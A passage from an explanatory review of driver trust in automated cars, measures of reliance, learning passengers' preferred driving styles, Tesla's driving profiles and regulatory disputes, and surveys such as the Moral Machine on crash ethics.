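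The third measure is behaviour, meaning how often drivers switch the system on and how often they intervene. This is closest to what matters for safety, but a count of interventions doesn't show whether they were necessary. Two drivers might each face 100 situations, 20 of which the car cannot handle. The first intervenes in 18 of those 20 and in 5 of the other 80. The second intervenes in 5 of the 20 and 18 of the 80. Both have intervened 23 times, but the second has missed three quarters of the situations the car could not handle.

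*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) distinguishes reported trust, willingness to hand over control, actual use, understanding of the system's limits, and readiness to take over. Questionnaires, gaze and behaviour can therefore disagree even when each measurement is accurate. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to look ahead. She glances up and answers that she is ready, but she may just have done as she was asked without understanding the situation.

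### A model of trust from second to second

If a car could estimate its driver's trust during a trip, it could respond before she relied on it too much. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, built a model for this at Purdue University. It tracks trust (T), perceived risk (R) and mental workload (W), each on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates them every second. The equation for trust is:

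T(k+1) = a·T(k) + b·d(k) + c

Here k counts the seconds, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The number a determines how much of the driver's present trust carries over to the next second, b is the effect of the construction zone, and c is a constant push up or down. Risk and workload have equations of the same form with their own numbers. The model then predicts that the driver will have the system on if at least one of three conditions holds:

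T > θ_T, or R < θ_R, or W > θ_W

Each θ is a threshold that differs from person to person. In the model, high workload alone is enough for a driver to let the car drive, even if they distrust it.

With invented values of a = 0.98, b = −0.01 and c = 0.014, a driver's trust settles at 0.7 on an ordinary road and starts to fall towards 0.2 when she enters a construction zone. If her threshold is 0.6 and neither risk nor workload keeps the system on, she takes over after 12 seconds. If the zone lasts 30 seconds, her trust is down to 0.47 by the end, and she drives by hand for another 41 seconds before switching the system back on, compared with 18 seconds by hand in the zone.

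Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model separately to each of 16 people aged 19 to 31, 12 of them women. Each person made one continuous trip through a simulated city. The researchers describe the car as Level 3, though they told participants to pay attention and be ready to take over at all times. Participants could switch the system on and off as they liked. At some intersections the simulation paused while they rated their trust, workload and the risk of an accident.

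When the researchers fitted the model to each person's whole trip, it correctly predicted whether the system was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 people. For three of those 13, however, it never predicted a change, which can still produce a high score if the driver rarely turns the system on or off.

As a harder test, the researchers took the seven people whose trips the model had described best, fitted it to the first half of each trip and used it to predict the second. It was more than 80% accurate for four of them, and for one of those four it predicted all three takeovers from about five minutes of earlier driving. For two others it was right only 41% and 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. One driver had reported no change in workload during the first half, so the model could not learn how her workload would change in the second.

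In a follow-up, *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) replaced the single estimate of each state with a range of possible values. Whenever the driver switches the system on or off or answers a question, the software rules out the values that don't fit the driver's action or answer. Twenty people took part. The researchers excluded three because they had not changed their use of the system early in the drive and two because they crashed.

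The researchers scored the predictions by how well they separated moments when the system was on from moments when it was off. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The new method averaged 0.74 when predicting 15 seconds ahead and 0.82 at 60 seconds. A more conventional method, which represents uncertainty with probabilities, scored 0.72 and 0.76. Scores varied so much between individuals that the 0.02 difference at 15 seconds may not be meaningful.

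Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that a car could use such estimates to give a very trusting driver more time to take over. That seems sensible, but the experiments cannot show which drivers trusted the car too much, because the simulated car could complete the entire route without errors. Participants' trust still tended to fall in construction zones. The model predicts only whether a driver will rely on the car. To judge whether she should, the car would also need an estimate of its own ability on the road ahead.

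### Training and experience of failure

Kraus and colleagues tested how trust changes when a car reaches a limit or fails. In their first study, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated car drove and overtook on a motorway. Everyone received a takeover request. Sixteen of them also experienced a malfunction, in which the car gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

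In the second study, 47 people made a similar drive without takeover requests. Before it, the researchers told about half of them that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. These people also experienced a malfunction and a safe stop during practice. The others learnt only that the car had a safe mode. About half of each group then had a malfunction during the main drive. Average trust changed as follows on the scale from 1 to 7:

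| Event | Before | Just after | After more driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request (31 people) | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, first study (16) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Malfunction without advance information, second study (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction with advance information, second study (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

A takeover request briefly lowered trust even though the car was working as designed. Trust fell further after a malfunction but soon recovered, and it hardly fell among people who had been told what might go wrong. This warning did not significantly reduce their trust at the start, so manufacturers have little reason to hide a car's weaknesses for fear of putting customers off.

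The people with advance information in the second study had received both an explanation and a demonstration, so that study alone cannot show which of the two helped. The explanation may have mattered more, because everyone in the first study had experienced a malfunction during practice without being told the reason, and trust still fell when the car malfunctioned again. However, the two studies differed in other ways, the groups were small, and the researchers did not directly test whether trust fell less with the information than without it.

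After a second takeover request near the end of the first study, average trust fell from about 5.9 to 5.5 and then to 5.3. The second request seemed to do more lasting damage, but some of the drop may come from a change of questionnaire, since the last rating came from a longer one. In the second study, final ratings on the longer questionnaire were also lower than the preceding ones in all four groups, although nobody had received a takeover request.

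It is less clear whether the recovery of trust was a good thing. The people in the first study whose car malfunctioned rated their trust at 5.99 by the end of the main drive, compared with 5.72 for those whose car had worked perfectly. The difference was not statistically significant, but trust in the less reliable car was evidently no lower by then. The simulated route was 37 km long, and a real car that stopped at the roadside once every 37 km would be almost unusable. Perhaps people had reasonably learnt that the car would stop safely when it failed. That lesson would be dangerous in a Level 2 car, which may fail without warning.

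The main risk of using a harmless failure to teach drivers about a car's limits is that their trust may recover before the drop has done any good. Bainbridge worried that staged failures would destroy operators' trust, but in these simulators it came back within minutes. A better demonstration would show drivers a failure that the car does not announce and let them practise noticing it, preferably in a simulator.

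### Displays and explanations

A driver could judge the car better if she could see what it detects. Jeevanandam and Jain cite an experiment that Sonoda and Wada published in 2017, in which displaying the system's awareness of the situation increased drivers' trust. More trust is an improvement only for drivers who trusted the car too little. A smooth animation of the surrounding traffic may make matters worse for a driver who already trusts the car too much. The display helps her only if she compares it with the road and notices that something is missing from the screen.

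In Cai and colleagues' simulator, the share of time people spent looking at a tablet was eight to nine times as large when control was changing hands as in manual driving. The tablet showed what the car perceived, along with the takeover messages and the button for switching modes. Every participant had one, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase was due to the information about what the car perceived. Even so, a driver who has a few seconds to find a gap in traffic should not spend them looking at a screen.

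Displaying uncertainty is a more direct way to lower trust at the right moment. The tablet did this simply, by rating the car's perception as excellent, medium or poor. Kraus and colleagues cite four studies, two of them on driving, in which continuous information about a system's reliability helped people reach an appropriate level of trust. Such a display works only for uncertainty that the car can detect. The rating can drop when dust or glare has visibly degraded the camera image, but it may stay at excellent when the software has mistaken a white lorry for the sky, and the driver will then be more confident than she would have been without the display. Drivers will also stop looking at a display that shows "medium" for most of every trip.

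The car can also explain its manoeuvres, for example by announcing that it is slowing down because a lane is closed ahead. An accurate explanation may help the driver predict what the car will do next time. But Feng warns that plausible wording can change a driver's confidence without any change in the car's competence. Feng cites evidence that drivers may rate takeover information more highly without being more aware of the situation, and a study in which passengers who negotiated with their car gave favourable ratings while trying to get round its refusal to speed.

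Feng also suggests that a car that talks well about routes could lead people to trust its driving more than they should. In Lee and See's terms, this would be a loss of functional specificity. Nobody has established that it happens. Researchers could test for it by varying the quality of the car's advice and the quality of its driving separately, and recording when people take over. They could test explanations similarly, by giving some drivers accurate reasons, some merely plausible ones, and others none. If plausible reasons increased trust as much as accurate ones but did not help people intervene at the right moments, the explanations would only be promoting the car.

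Explanations also take time. Speaking a ten-word sentence takes about four seconds, longer than the average takeover in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected. Explanations are therefore better suited to a quiet stretch of road, or to the minutes after a trip, than to an urgent takeover.

### What a product name promises

Drivers form beliefs about a car before they first sit in it, partly from the maker's advertising. Kraus and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which the information people received beforehand about a system's trustworthiness affected how much they trusted it when they later used it. A product name is a brief form of such information, and owners see it every time they switch the feature on.

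The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took Tesla to an administrative court over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". According to SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*, the DMV objected to marketing that Tesla had used since May 2021, which included both names and a claim that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published this. The DMV filed its accusations in November 2023, and Tesla later changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

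A judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded in November that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days each. In December the California DMV accepted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name before the sales suspension would apply. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would keep both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

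Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Electrek pointed out that it had taken regulatory action and a ruling to make the company stop. Tesla's argument may bear on whether the department treated it fairly, but not on what buyers believed, because a regulator's knowledge that a car needs supervision does not help a customer who has seen only the name.

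Buyers have also sued Tesla, claiming it deceived them into believing its cars could fully drive themselves. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the buyers could not proceed as a class, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, but it did not rule that the statement was true.

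Neither case measured how many drivers the names had misled, or by how much. A survey could do so by describing the same Level 2 feature to randomly assigned groups, using a different name for each, and asking whether the driver may read a message or take a nap. Any difference between the groups would be due to the name. The survey should include both people who have never used the feature and long-standing owners, because Lee and See report that general expectations matter most in unfamiliar situations and less with experience. A new name may therefore influence a buyer or weekend renter more than an owner who has used the system for years. The Tesla owner who told NBC that he sleeps while the car drives gave the car's improvement, not its name, as his reason.

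## Making the car drive as its passengers want

A driver may trust her car to get her to work safely and still dislike how it drives. One car stays three seconds behind the lorry ahead and slows early for a junction, while another stays two seconds behind and brakes late. Both driving styles can be safe and legal. A person at the wheel adjusts her distance and braking without thinking, but once the car is driving she has to put up with its style for the whole trip.

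### How people drive and how they want to be driven

An obvious solution is to record how the owner drives and have the car imitate her. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested whether people want this. They recruited 15 students, 12 of them aged 18 to 24, for two sessions in a driving simulator.

In the first session, each student drove about 15 km on simulated expressways and city streets. In the second, the students were passengers while the car handled some of the same situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, the student's own from the first session, and another student's. Nobody told them that one of the styles was their own. The researchers had also changed the scenery and smoothed out small steering movements, because people in a pilot test had recognised their own clumsy braking.

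The students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers separately calculated how defensive each style was, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in turns.

On average, the students preferred a driving style significantly more defensive than their own, but they thought it was their own. In each situation, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify the style that was actually closest. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving.

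The preference for defensive driving was significant in only two of the four situations, and in another the students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. Several had left so much room when changing lanes that they disliked it as passengers. Six of the 15 apparently preferred their own style every time. The significance test treated about 60 choices from only 15 people as separate evidence, so the result is less certain than it looks. The simulator also did not move, so nobody felt the car brake. However, Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control, which makes their main finding more plausible.

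If the finding holds, a car that copies a driver's habits will often drive in a way she doesn't want as a passenger. Many researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, in which software observes a person's driving and infers the goals that would explain it. Even accurate software learns her goals as a driver, which may differ from her goals as a passenger. Her driving also reflects her limitations. If she brakes late because she noticed a queue late, she doesn't want her car to do the same. A robotaxi passenger without a licence has no driving to copy.

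Asking a passenger to describe her preferred style is not much better, because she may answer "like me" and mean a style she only imagines she has. But most people can say which of two rides they liked more, and software can learn from their answers.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference learning starts with a list of features that describe a manoeuvre in numbers, such as how hard the car brakes or how long it waits. The passenger experiences two versions of the manoeuvre and says which she prefers. From her answers, the software estimates a weight for each feature, which measures how much she likes or dislikes it. The car then uses the weights to plan later manoeuvres.

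In an invented example, the software considers only peak braking and delay, and starts with these weights:

score = −0.5 × peak braking (m/s²) − 0.1 × delay (s)

On ride A, the car waits 10 seconds for a large gap at a junction and never brakes harder than 2 m/s². On ride B, it loses only 4 seconds but brakes at 4 m/s². Ride A scores −1.0 for braking and −1.0 for delay, a total of −2.0. Ride B scores −2.0 for braking and −0.4 for delay, a total of −2.4. Under the logit rule, which turns differences in score into probabilities, the passenger should prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%.

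Suppose she picks B. The software then takes a small step, here of size 0.01, towards weights that would have made her answer more likely:

new weight = old weight + 0.01 × (1 − probability of her answer) × (feature of chosen ride − feature of rejected ride)

The probability of her answer was 40%, so the middle term is 0.60. The weight for braking becomes −0.5 + 0.01 × 0.60 × (4 − 2), or about −0.49. The weight for delay becomes −0.1 + 0.01 × 0.60 × (4 − 10), or about −0.14. With the new weights, the predicted probability that she prefers A falls to 54%. If she had picked A, the more probable answer, the middle term would have been 0.40 and the weights would have changed less.

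The ratio of the two weights is the software's estimate of how long she would wait to avoid an extra 1 m/s² of braking. Her answer lowered that estimate from 5 seconds to about 3.6 seconds.

To plan a manoeuvre, the car generates several safe, legal options, scores them and carries out the best. Suppose another option, ride C, crosses the junction with 3 m/s² of braking and a delay of 6 seconds. Under the old weights, C scores −2.1, which is lower than A. Under the new weights, C scores about −2.28, ahead of A at −2.34 and B at −2.50, so the car chooses a ride that the passenger has never compared with any other.

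One answer should probably not have too much influence, because the passenger may have been in a hurry that morning or pressed the wrong button. Many systems therefore estimate a range of plausible weights and narrow it as answers come in. They can also learn faster by choosing comparisons whose answers they cannot confidently predict.

More seriously, the software can explain her answers only with the features on its list. If she chose B because the car on ride A had stopped uncomfortably close to a cyclist, the software will infer that she minds waiting. More answers will not correct this mistake unless somebody adds distance from cyclists to the list.

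### A controller that predicts motion sickness

Motion sickness is one thing that a list of speeds and braking forces leaves out. People get carsick when their eyes and inner ears give them conflicting information about how they are moving. The sickness builds up over time and depends on where they are looking, so the braking force at one moment is not enough to predict it. The commuter who reads her mail on the motorway may feel ill during a ride she would have enjoyed while looking out of the window.

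Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, designed a controller that predicts this. It plans ten seconds ahead, revises the plan four times a second, and looks for the plan with the lowest total cost:

cost = 0.5 × (w₁ × slowness + w₂ × sickness + w₃ × harsh acceleration) + 0.5 × collision risk

The three passenger weights add up to 1, and the software learns them from comparisons. The weight for collision risk is fixed, so a passenger's answers cannot reduce it. A separate safety supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of every plan and replaces the command if the car would leave the road or come too close to another vehicle.

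The passenger does not have to answer any questions. The researchers assume that the car can measure her emotions and that she prefers whichever of two drives has the higher average emotion score. They tested the controller on three simulated passengers, each at low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness. Alice cares only about speed. Bob weighs speed against acceleration and sickness. Zoey enjoys speed until her sickness reaches 1 on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting), and then her score drops sharply.

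For each combination, the controller learned from 256 simulated drives of up to a minute each, or about four hours of riding. Average emotion scores then rose in seven of the nine cases. The worst failure was with Zoey, who is highly susceptible to sickness. In one of her four test drives, her sickness stayed at or above 1 for almost eight seconds, and her average score over the four drives fell from 0.75 to −33. A weighted sum always allows extra speed to make up for a little more sickness, but no amount of speed makes up for it once Zoey reaches her limit. A car would have to rule out plans that reach such a limit instead of weighing sickness against its other goals.

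The learned weights also described the passengers poorly. Bob's score depends strongly on sickness, yet the software learned a sickness weight of only 0.027 for the highly susceptible Bob. Harsh acceleration also makes people sick, so either feature can account for much the same answers. The researchers tested two simpler versions, each with one of these features removed. Each simpler version produced the highest average emotion score in four of the nine cases, and the full version did so in only one.

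The passenger's taste still affected safety even though the weight for collision risk was fixed. The researchers measured how many seconds the car had before it would hit the nearest threat if both kept their speed and direction. The lowest value in each test drive averaged 4.5 seconds for the least susceptible Bob and 1.55 seconds for the most susceptible Alice. The supervisor had to intervene in 4.3% of control steps for this Alice and 1.25% for this Bob.

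No car collided in almost 3,500 drives with the full system. But the car exceeded its limits on movement in 106 control steps, either when the planner found no solution and used a simple fallback or when the supervisor took over. In the worst case, its sideways acceleration reached 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2. Few road tyres could provide that much grip, so a real car would probably have skidded. Mo and colleagues say that the fallback and the supervisor must both respect the limits before anyone builds the system into a vehicle.

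### Copying a driver and setting a slider

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also had software learn from a person's own driving, but let the person change the style with a spoken or written request. Thirty drivers filled in a questionnaire about themselves and drove through 20 situations in a simulator. The software learned to turn each driver's answers into a set of numbers that matched that person's driving and differed from other people's. A neural network uses these numbers, camera images and an instruction such as "I'm late for work" to steer and control the speed.

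To train the network to follow instructions, the researchers had a language model translate each one into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, which experts then checked. An aggressive instruction gives more weight to efficiency and lets the car come closer to a collision before the software penalises it. In the simulator, where a route ended at the first collision, the car averaged 28 km/h and succeeded on 67% of routes with aggressive instructions, compared with 22 km/h and 72% with conservative ones. Even with conservative instructions, it failed on 28% of routes, so it is far from ready for real streets.

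Ten evaluators compared recordings of four drivers with the network's imitations and rated their similarity at 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10 on average, against 3.5 to 6.2 for an older method. The network had not been trained on two of the four drivers, which suggests that a questionnaire can reveal something about a new owner's driving. But the evaluators rated only similarity, and in Basu and colleagues' experiment people did not necessarily prefer a car that drove like them.

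*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead gave the driver a slider, much like the one Mercedes-Benz is considering. It runs from −1 for conservative to 1 for aggressive, and the driver can move it during the trip. The software learned the scale by comparing pairs of recorded actions, as in the invented example, but a formula made the comparisons rather than a passenger. It rated an action as more aggressive if the car was going faster, using more throttle, closer to another vehicle or further out of its lane. The researchers chose a formula to save labour, but it means the scale reflects their idea of aggressive driving. The driver expresses her own preference only by moving the slider.

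In 20 simulated scenarios, the car safely completed 92% of the distance on average, compared with 79% for a system with three fixed styles and 51% for one that only imitated the recorded drivers. Results varied so much between scenarios that the lead over the fixed styles could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also found that the same slider setting could produce full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction, so a driver might have to keep adjusting the slider.

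| System | Input from the person | Method | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | Emotion score, assumed to be measurable | Learns weights from comparisons and predicts sickness | Simulation with 3 invented passengers | Higher average score in 7 of 9 cases |
| Wang and colleagues | Questionnaire and instructions | Imitates the driver, then adjusts to the instruction | Simulation with 30 drivers' recordings and 10 evaluators | Similarity of 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10 |
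| Liu and colleagues | Slider | Imitates recorded driving at the chosen level of aggressiveness | Simulation with 20 scenarios | 92% of the distance completed safely |

All three systems have run only in simulation, and the researchers did not ask people how it felt to be a passenger. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier system, Talk2Drive, which used a language model to interpret the passenger's commands. In another group's field experiments with it, drivers took over less often than before, but only in simple parking and junction scenarios with little traffic.

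### Why a smile can mislead the car

Mo and colleagues' controller needs a way to tell how a passenger feels. A camera that reads facial expressions would be convenient because many cars already have a camera to monitor the driver. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*. They put 32 people in a simulator that tilted and shook to reproduce the movements of a real vehicle on a test track as it took a bend and stopped at a stop sign, in either a calm or a more dynamic style. In some runs, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. Participants used a knob to rate their comfort continuously from 0 to 10.

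Knob readings showed clear discomfort during the bend and the braking, followed by relief. The pedestrian made no significant difference with the calm style but doubled the drop in comfort with the dynamic style, even though the car moved identically up to the stop with and without one. People were evidently responding to what would happen if the car failed to stop, as well as to the forces on their bodies. Software that learns only from braking and delay would treat the rides with and without a pedestrian as the same.

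Their faces showed very little of this. Of the 24 people analysed in the most uncomfortable condition, 15 had no detectable reaction. Of the other nine, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression and made up 0.19% of the total. The recognition software is known to be weak at identifying fear, but the researchers also watched the videos and found no visible reactions it had missed.

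A car that treated smiles as approval could learn to brake late for pedestrians. Most passengers who reacted to an event the first time reacted less or not at all when it was repeated, though their knob ratings stayed fairly consistent, so the car might also wrongly infer that they had stopped minding. It would also work better for some passengers than for others, because the software could not reliably read some faces due to glasses, a lowered head or skin tone.

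Skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, was more informative. Van Elburg and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the knob ratings and counted a prediction as correct if it was within one or two points. The network was right 63% of the time when it used only the car's acceleration, 56% when it used only skin conductance and 65% when it used both, so the sensor added little to the acceleration data. The network may be less accurate on a new route, because every participant experienced the same few drives. Skin conductance also rises with any kind of arousal, so it cannot distinguish a frightened passenger from one who is feeling sick or working hard.

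For now, a knob or a short question measures a passenger's comfort more reliably than a camera does. But a passenger who has to keep rating her comfort with a knob can't read her mail.

### Wishes, feelings and fellow passengers

Even a perfect measurement of comfort would not settle what the car should do when a passenger's feelings conflict with her instructions. Suppose the commuter tells her car that she is late, then grips the seat as it speeds up. The car could slow down against her instruction or carry on despite her discomfort, though she may well have accepted some discomfort to arrive sooner.

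It would help to tell her that driving at 110 km/h instead of 100 would save less than two minutes on her 20-minute stretch of motorway. She might then withdraw the request. If she repeats it, her instruction is a better basis for setting the speed than the car's guess about her feelings.

A passenger's preferences may also change with the situation and with her trust in the car. *Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, by Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, names both as factors in whether people want a more defensive or a more aggressive car. A new owner might start with a gentle style and want a brisker one after a month. Mo and colleagues assume that preferences stay the same throughout learning, so their software cannot follow such a change. Designers could give recent answers more weight than old ones, but the software would then learn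 more slowly.

People also differ in how they perceive the same car. In 2019 the University of Michigan School of Information described a study in which people judged a car's personality and safety. They rated its safety 8.9% to 13.8% higher if they thought the car was agreeable, conscientious or emotionally stable. People who were highly agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable themselves felt least safe in a car that seemed less so. One of the researchers imagined a shared car that connects to a passenger's phone when they get in and adopts their preferred driving style.

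That works for one passenger at a time. When two people share a car, the car has to combine their preferences, and adding up their scores can unfairly favour the passenger who answers more consistently. In the example of rides A and B, the first passenger, with weights of −0.5 for braking and −0.1 for delay, prefers A by 0.4 points. A second passenger, with weights of −0.1 and −0.1, prefers B by 0.4 points, so the total is a tie. If the second passenger gave more consistent answers, the logit rule would represent that with larger weights, perhaps −0.2 and −0.2. Her trade-off between braking and delay would be unchanged, but she would prefer B by 0.8 points, and the total would favour B.

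The car could avoid this by scaling everyone's weights to the same total, as Mo and colleagues do with a single passenger. But a compromise may still be wrong if one person is impatient and the other is about to be sick. It seems better to set a limit on harsh movements to suit the passenger most prone to motion sickness, and to balance the remaining preferences within that limit. The car would need to identify everyone on board, including passengers whose preferences nobody has recorded, such as a child.

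### Driving profiles in cars on sale

Owners of cars on sale today can choose from a short list of driving profiles. Tesla has offered them for several years. InsideEVs described an early version with three profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. Chill kept a larger following distance and changed lanes to gain speed less often. Average and Assertive let the car roll through stop signs, which is illegal. The profiles were hard to tell apart in normal driving.

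By August 2026 Tesla had five driving profiles, which the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes. Sloth, the default, drives at or below the speed limit. Chill uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes, while Standard adjusts its speed to the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still, with even more lane changes. Only the description of Sloth mentions the speed limit.

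With profiles, drivers have less precise control than they had before. In an earlier edition of Tesla's manual, from April 2025, they could also set how far above the speed limit the car might go, as a percentage. Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, says that the scroll button on the steering wheel now selects a profile instead of an exact speed margin, and that more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. Each profile combines several features in proportions that Tesla has chosen, so none matches what a driver wants if they prefer quick acceleration but few lane changes.

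The car also saves the last profile and uses it again on the next trip, when the driver may no longer be in a hurry. It stores the choice with the driver's personal settings, so the passengers behind her have no say in it. A designer could make the faster profiles expire at the end of each trip, and the driver would need only one turn of the scroll button to select one again.

In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max after drivers reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit (Shepardson, 2025). The agency added that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws (Claims Journal, *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*, 2025). That is consistent with Level 2, but it is odd to make the driver responsible for preventing speeding after she has selected a profile advertised as a way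 to go faster.

Earlier that month, the agency had opened a broader investigation into traffic violations by 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, based on 58 reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Ott (2026) writes in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that complaints had risen to 62 by December and included running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Such errors can happen in any profile, so blaming the faster ones would be wrong. To find out whether the profile matters, NHTSA would need to know which one was active in each case and how far people drive with each.

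The available profiles also differ between countries. When Tesla brought the system's latest version to Australia in June 2026, The Driven found four profiles, from Sloth to Hurry, but not Mad Max.

### What a robotaxi passenger can still decide

A robotaxi passenger doesn't even have the scroll button. She chooses the destination, and robotaxi services generally let her change it during the trip, ask the car to pull over, or call the company's staff. But the company sets the car's following distance, speed and braking, usually in the same way for everyone.

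When a passenger asks the car to stop, it has to find a suitable place before it can do so. On a motorway, the next exit may be 3 km away, which takes almost two minutes at 100 km/h. A passenger who feels ill or frightened may think the car has ignored her, so it should confirm the request immediately and show where it will stop. If she has a medical emergency, it may be better to change the destination to a hospital, and a member of staff could help her decide.

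A company should not take an unused stop button as a sign that its passengers are comfortable. Van Elburg and colleagues' simulator had a large red emergency button that all participants knew about. None of them pressed it or mentioned wanting to, even on runs where they turned the comfort knob well down. People seem to tolerate a good deal of discomfort before they stop a ride, and some may not book another one.

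Changing the destination has limits as well. The car can go only where its operating conditions allow, so a passenger who wants to continue to a suburb outside the service area has to get out and find another way there. For a teenager travelling alone, the company also has to decide whether a parent must approve the change.

Passengers' lack of control over speed matters most when they notice the car making a mistake. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition, with three links to videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. The agency estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected, and the report lists no crashes or injuries. The allegation is unproven. A supervising driver who saw her car speeding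 past a school could brake, but a robotaxi passenger could only report it or ask the car to stop.

Companies could give passengers more influence without giving them driving controls. An easily understood "gentler ride" button could make the car accelerate more softly, take bends more slowly and leave a larger gap. A button for a faster ride is harder to justify, because people outside the car would share the risk. After the trip, the app could ask whether the braking at a particular junction was too hard, about right or too cautious. Most passengers will never ride for as many hours as Mo and colleagues' simulated passengers did, so the software would have to start from what other passengers preferred and adjust the driving style a little with each answer.

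## Weighing passengers against everyone else on the road

When a robotaxi overtakes a cyclist instead of waiting behind her, its passenger arrives a little sooner and the cyclist bears most of the extra danger. The passenger chose and paid for the trip, but nobody asked the cyclist, or the pedestrians and other drivers along the route, how much risk they would accept to save the passenger time.

Human drivers impose the same kind of risk, but each decides on the spot, usually without thinking. A company programs or trains its software beforehand and installs it in thousands of cars, so people can argue in advance about what the car should do. The argument began with an extreme case, an unavoidable crash in which the software can only determine who dies.

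### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys that put such cases to Americans between June and November 2015. In the first, 182 people considered a car that must either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger, and 76% of them thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. They also rated how carmakers should program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of deaths), and the median answer was 85. The researchers call a car that minimises deaths utilitarian, after the moral theory that the right action is the one with the best overall results.

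In the second survey, an average of 23% of people approved of the sacrifice when it would save only one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved. In the third survey, people rated the sacrifice above the middle of the scale on average, even when they imagined a family member in the car with them.

The same people did not want to own the car they approved of. On a scale that ran up to 100, these were their median ratings of how likely they were to buy each kind:

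| Survey | Protects its passengers, or no regulation | Minimises deaths, or regulation requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Third (259 people, imagining a family member on board) | 50 | 19 |
| Sixth (393 people, asked about government regulation) | 59 | 21 |

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Most people seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each would rather ride in a car that protects her while other people's cars minimise deaths. The usual remedy is a law that binds everybody, as with compulsory vaccination. But in the fifth survey, average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when it would save ten lives.

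The researchers warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents if it discourages people from buying cars that crash less often. In a hypothetical example, a million ordinary cars are involved in 100 deaths a year and a million driverless cars in 50. The utilitarian rule would prevent one of those 50. If the rule leads 2% of buyers to keep their ordinary cars, that adds about one death a year, which cancels the rule's benefit.

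It is hard to say how many people such a rule would deter from buying. Everybody in the sixth survey rated both the regulated and the unregulated car, which drew attention to the difference, and had just imagined dying in the regulated one. A real buyer is more likely to be thinking about the price. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last. Robotaxis also change the problem, because passengers don't buy the software and only decide whether to get in. The company has to satisfy both them and the city that lets it operate.

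### The Moral Machine

The best-known study of these choices, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), analysed 39.61 million decisions made in an online game by players from 233 countries and territories. Players saw a car about to have a fatal accident and chose which of two groups would die. The game varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low status, passengers or pedestrians, crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car would have to swerve to spare them.

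Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character was 49 percentage points more likely to survive than an old one, so in a straight choice between the two, players spared the young about three times in four. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but less strongly.

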